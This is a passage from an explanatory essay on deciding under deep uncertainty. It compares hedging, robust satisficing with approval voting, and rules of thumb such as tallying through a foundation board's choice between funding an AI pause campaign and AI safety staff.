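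Unawareness causes this problem on a larger scale. The board's hedge works because the board knows what could go wrong with each project and knows that the other project would do well in that case. Suppose there is a forecast that nobody on the board has thought of, in which each half-project is worth −3 and the combination is therefore worth −6. The board can't choose a third project to offset this loss, because it hasn't imagined the danger. It also can't assume that the unknown effects of its two projects are independent, because the same small community of researchers and funders probably thought of both and may have overlooked the same things about each.

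St Jules notes that donors don't have to hedge against every side effect at once, since they or others can deal with some of them later. The board could keep money in reserve and spend it when problems appear. This would help if the pause campaign made a particular company more reckless, but not if the first sign of trouble were an AI system taking permanent control.

It also matters who does the hedging. Suppose another foundation already pays for the safety staff, and the board spends its whole budget on the pause campaign. Together the two foundations produce +4 under each forecast. But the board's own contribution is worth +6 or −2, depending on the forecast, so it has no determinate sign. St Jules doubts that a loosely defined group like the effective altruism community has moral reasons of its own, beyond the practical benefits of coordinating. If he is right, the board can't justify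 its campaign by the combined result alone.

For the forecasts it covers, hedging recommends an AI intervention over both doing nothing and the research grant. It doesn't rule out putting everything into the pause campaign, which is worth 4 more than the split if companies obey and 4 less if they cheat.

### Doing acceptably well in many scenarios

One method that engineers and policy analysts use for decisions like these is Robust Decision Making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, have developed since around 2000. Analysts simulate many possible futures on a computer, instead of predicting one, and look for policies that perform reasonably well in most of them. Mogensen and Thorstad call this standard *robust satisficing*, where "satisficing" means settling for a result that is good enough.

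An early study of climate policy compared a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-efficient technology, and both together. The analysts didn't know how strongly energy costs affect growth, among other things, so they tested the policies on 1,611 sets of assumptions. Using both policies could do better than the tax alone if people had varied preferences and either they could learn about new technologies by adopting them or the technologies offered large increasing returns to scale.

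Mogensen and Thorstad make the method precise by comparing it to an election in which each probability function approves every option whose expected value is above some fixed threshold. The option with the most approvals wins. This is the approval voting that Elkin uses for moral views, applied to forecasts. It avoids a problem with counting only first choices. Suppose 60% of the functions rank a mix of taxes and subsidies first and 40% rank a tax first. If someone divides the mix into a version with large subsidies and a version with small ones, each might get 30% of the first choices, and the tax would win. With approvals, a function that ranks one version first can also approve the other.

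The result for the board depends on the threshold. If the board divides its budget between the campaign and the staff, the number of its two original forecasts that approve each option is:

| Threshold | Pause campaign | Safety staff | Half to each | Research grant | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 or better | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 or better | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| +2 or better | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
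| +5 or better | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a threshold of +2, robust satisficing recommends dividing the budget. At 0, the divided budget ties with the research grant and with doing nothing, though the board could still reject those two because the divided budget beats them under every function. At +5, the standard permits either large project but not the divided budget. Lempert's group usually measures regret instead, which is how far an option falls short of the best one available. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed threshold because adding an option then can't change which of the others are good enough. They also think an outcome can be catastrophic even if nobody could have prevented it.

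A more serious problem is how to choose the scenarios. Suppose the foundation's analysts write ten scenarios, and companies obey the pause in seven of them. With a threshold of 0, the pause campaign is acceptable in seven and the safety staff in three. A skeptic then points out that companies could cheat in many ways, by hiding chips, moving abroad or training in secret for a government, and divides the three cheating scenarios into ten. The staff are now acceptable in ten scenarios and the campaign in seven, though nobody has learned anything new about whether companies would cheat. Approval voting stops people from changing the result by dividing up the options, but they can still change it by dividing up the scenarios.

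Counting scenarios amounts to giving each of them the same probability, as with the colors of the book. Mogensen and Thorstad raise this worry themselves, since the method is meant for situations in which nobody can justify a single set of probabilities. They suggest a possible answer for analysts who count probability functions instead of scenarios. If the evidence really is imprecise, no single function in the representor is correct, so weights on the functions needn't be probabilities that each is correct. They aren't sure how many people this will persuade, and they think the worry is harder to answer for scenarios, because exactly one scenario will come true and weights on scenarios therefore behave like probabilities.

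The weights can have the same effect as probabilities. The earlier campaign's chance of helping ran from 0.4 to 0.7. Someone who weights the two ends equally gets an average of 0.55, which makes the campaign worth +10, the same as if she had started with that single number. Robust satisficing counts approvals instead of averaging, so it needn't give the same result, but it still depends on how much of the representor lies on each side of the threshold. The donor has to justify how she measures that, but she adopted a representor because she couldn't justify this kind of choice.

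The method does help reduce unawareness. Analysts search the simulations for cases where a policy fails, and ask participants to invent policies that would do better. A board that did this might discover the forecast in which both of its projects backfire. Options that do well in many known scenarios might also be more likely to avoid disaster in unknown ones, but Mogensen and Thorstad aren't sure they endorse this argument. We would usually settle such a question by checking how past decisions turned out, but Mogensen and Thorstad point out that the tools are too new for anyone to have seen their long-run results, and that existing studies look at how people use the tools and what they think of them.

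### Rules of thumb

Thorstad and Mogensen had earlier defended a simpler approach in *Heuristics for clueless agents* (2020). They argue that people can rationally use rules of thumb that simplify long-run effects or ignore them completely. They distinguish between a rational way of deciding and a rational choice. Thinking through the next thousand years before every purchase would take too long, so it is sensible to use a quicker procedure even though it leaves out most of what matters.

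Under tallying, a well-known rule of thumb, the board would list some considerations, count how many favor each project and pick the one with the higher count. Suppose it asks which project is easier to reverse, which produces results it can check within two years, which has more support from experts and which would do more if it succeeded. If the safety staff win on the first three and the pause campaign wins on the fourth, the board picks the safety staff. But the pause campaign might win if the board dropped two of those questions and asked instead which project works without one company's cooperation and which affects every company. So the board has to justify its choice of questions, much as the analysts have to justify their scenarios.

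In ordinary life, people can justify a rule of thumb by its record. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, has observed that following common-sense morality often seems to lead to unexpectedly good outcomes, and violating it to unexpectedly bad ones. In *Why expect “heuristics” to be robust to unknown unknowns?*, DiGiovanni asks why a rule that works well despite surprises on a local scale should also do so over the whole future. He raises the same question about Thorstad and Mogensen's claim that heuristics produce effective decisions. A rule against deceiving the public has a good record over years and decades, and the board has reasons to follow it that don't depend on long-run effects. But the rule permits both an honest pause campaign and honest spending on safety staff.

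Thorstad and Mogensen's defense works better for the shopper than for the board. She can ignore the next thousand years because her purchase was never meant to affect them. If the board would fund either project mainly for its effect on the long-run future, a rule that ignores this effect can be a reasonable way to decide, but the board can't use it to determine whether either project serves its purpose.
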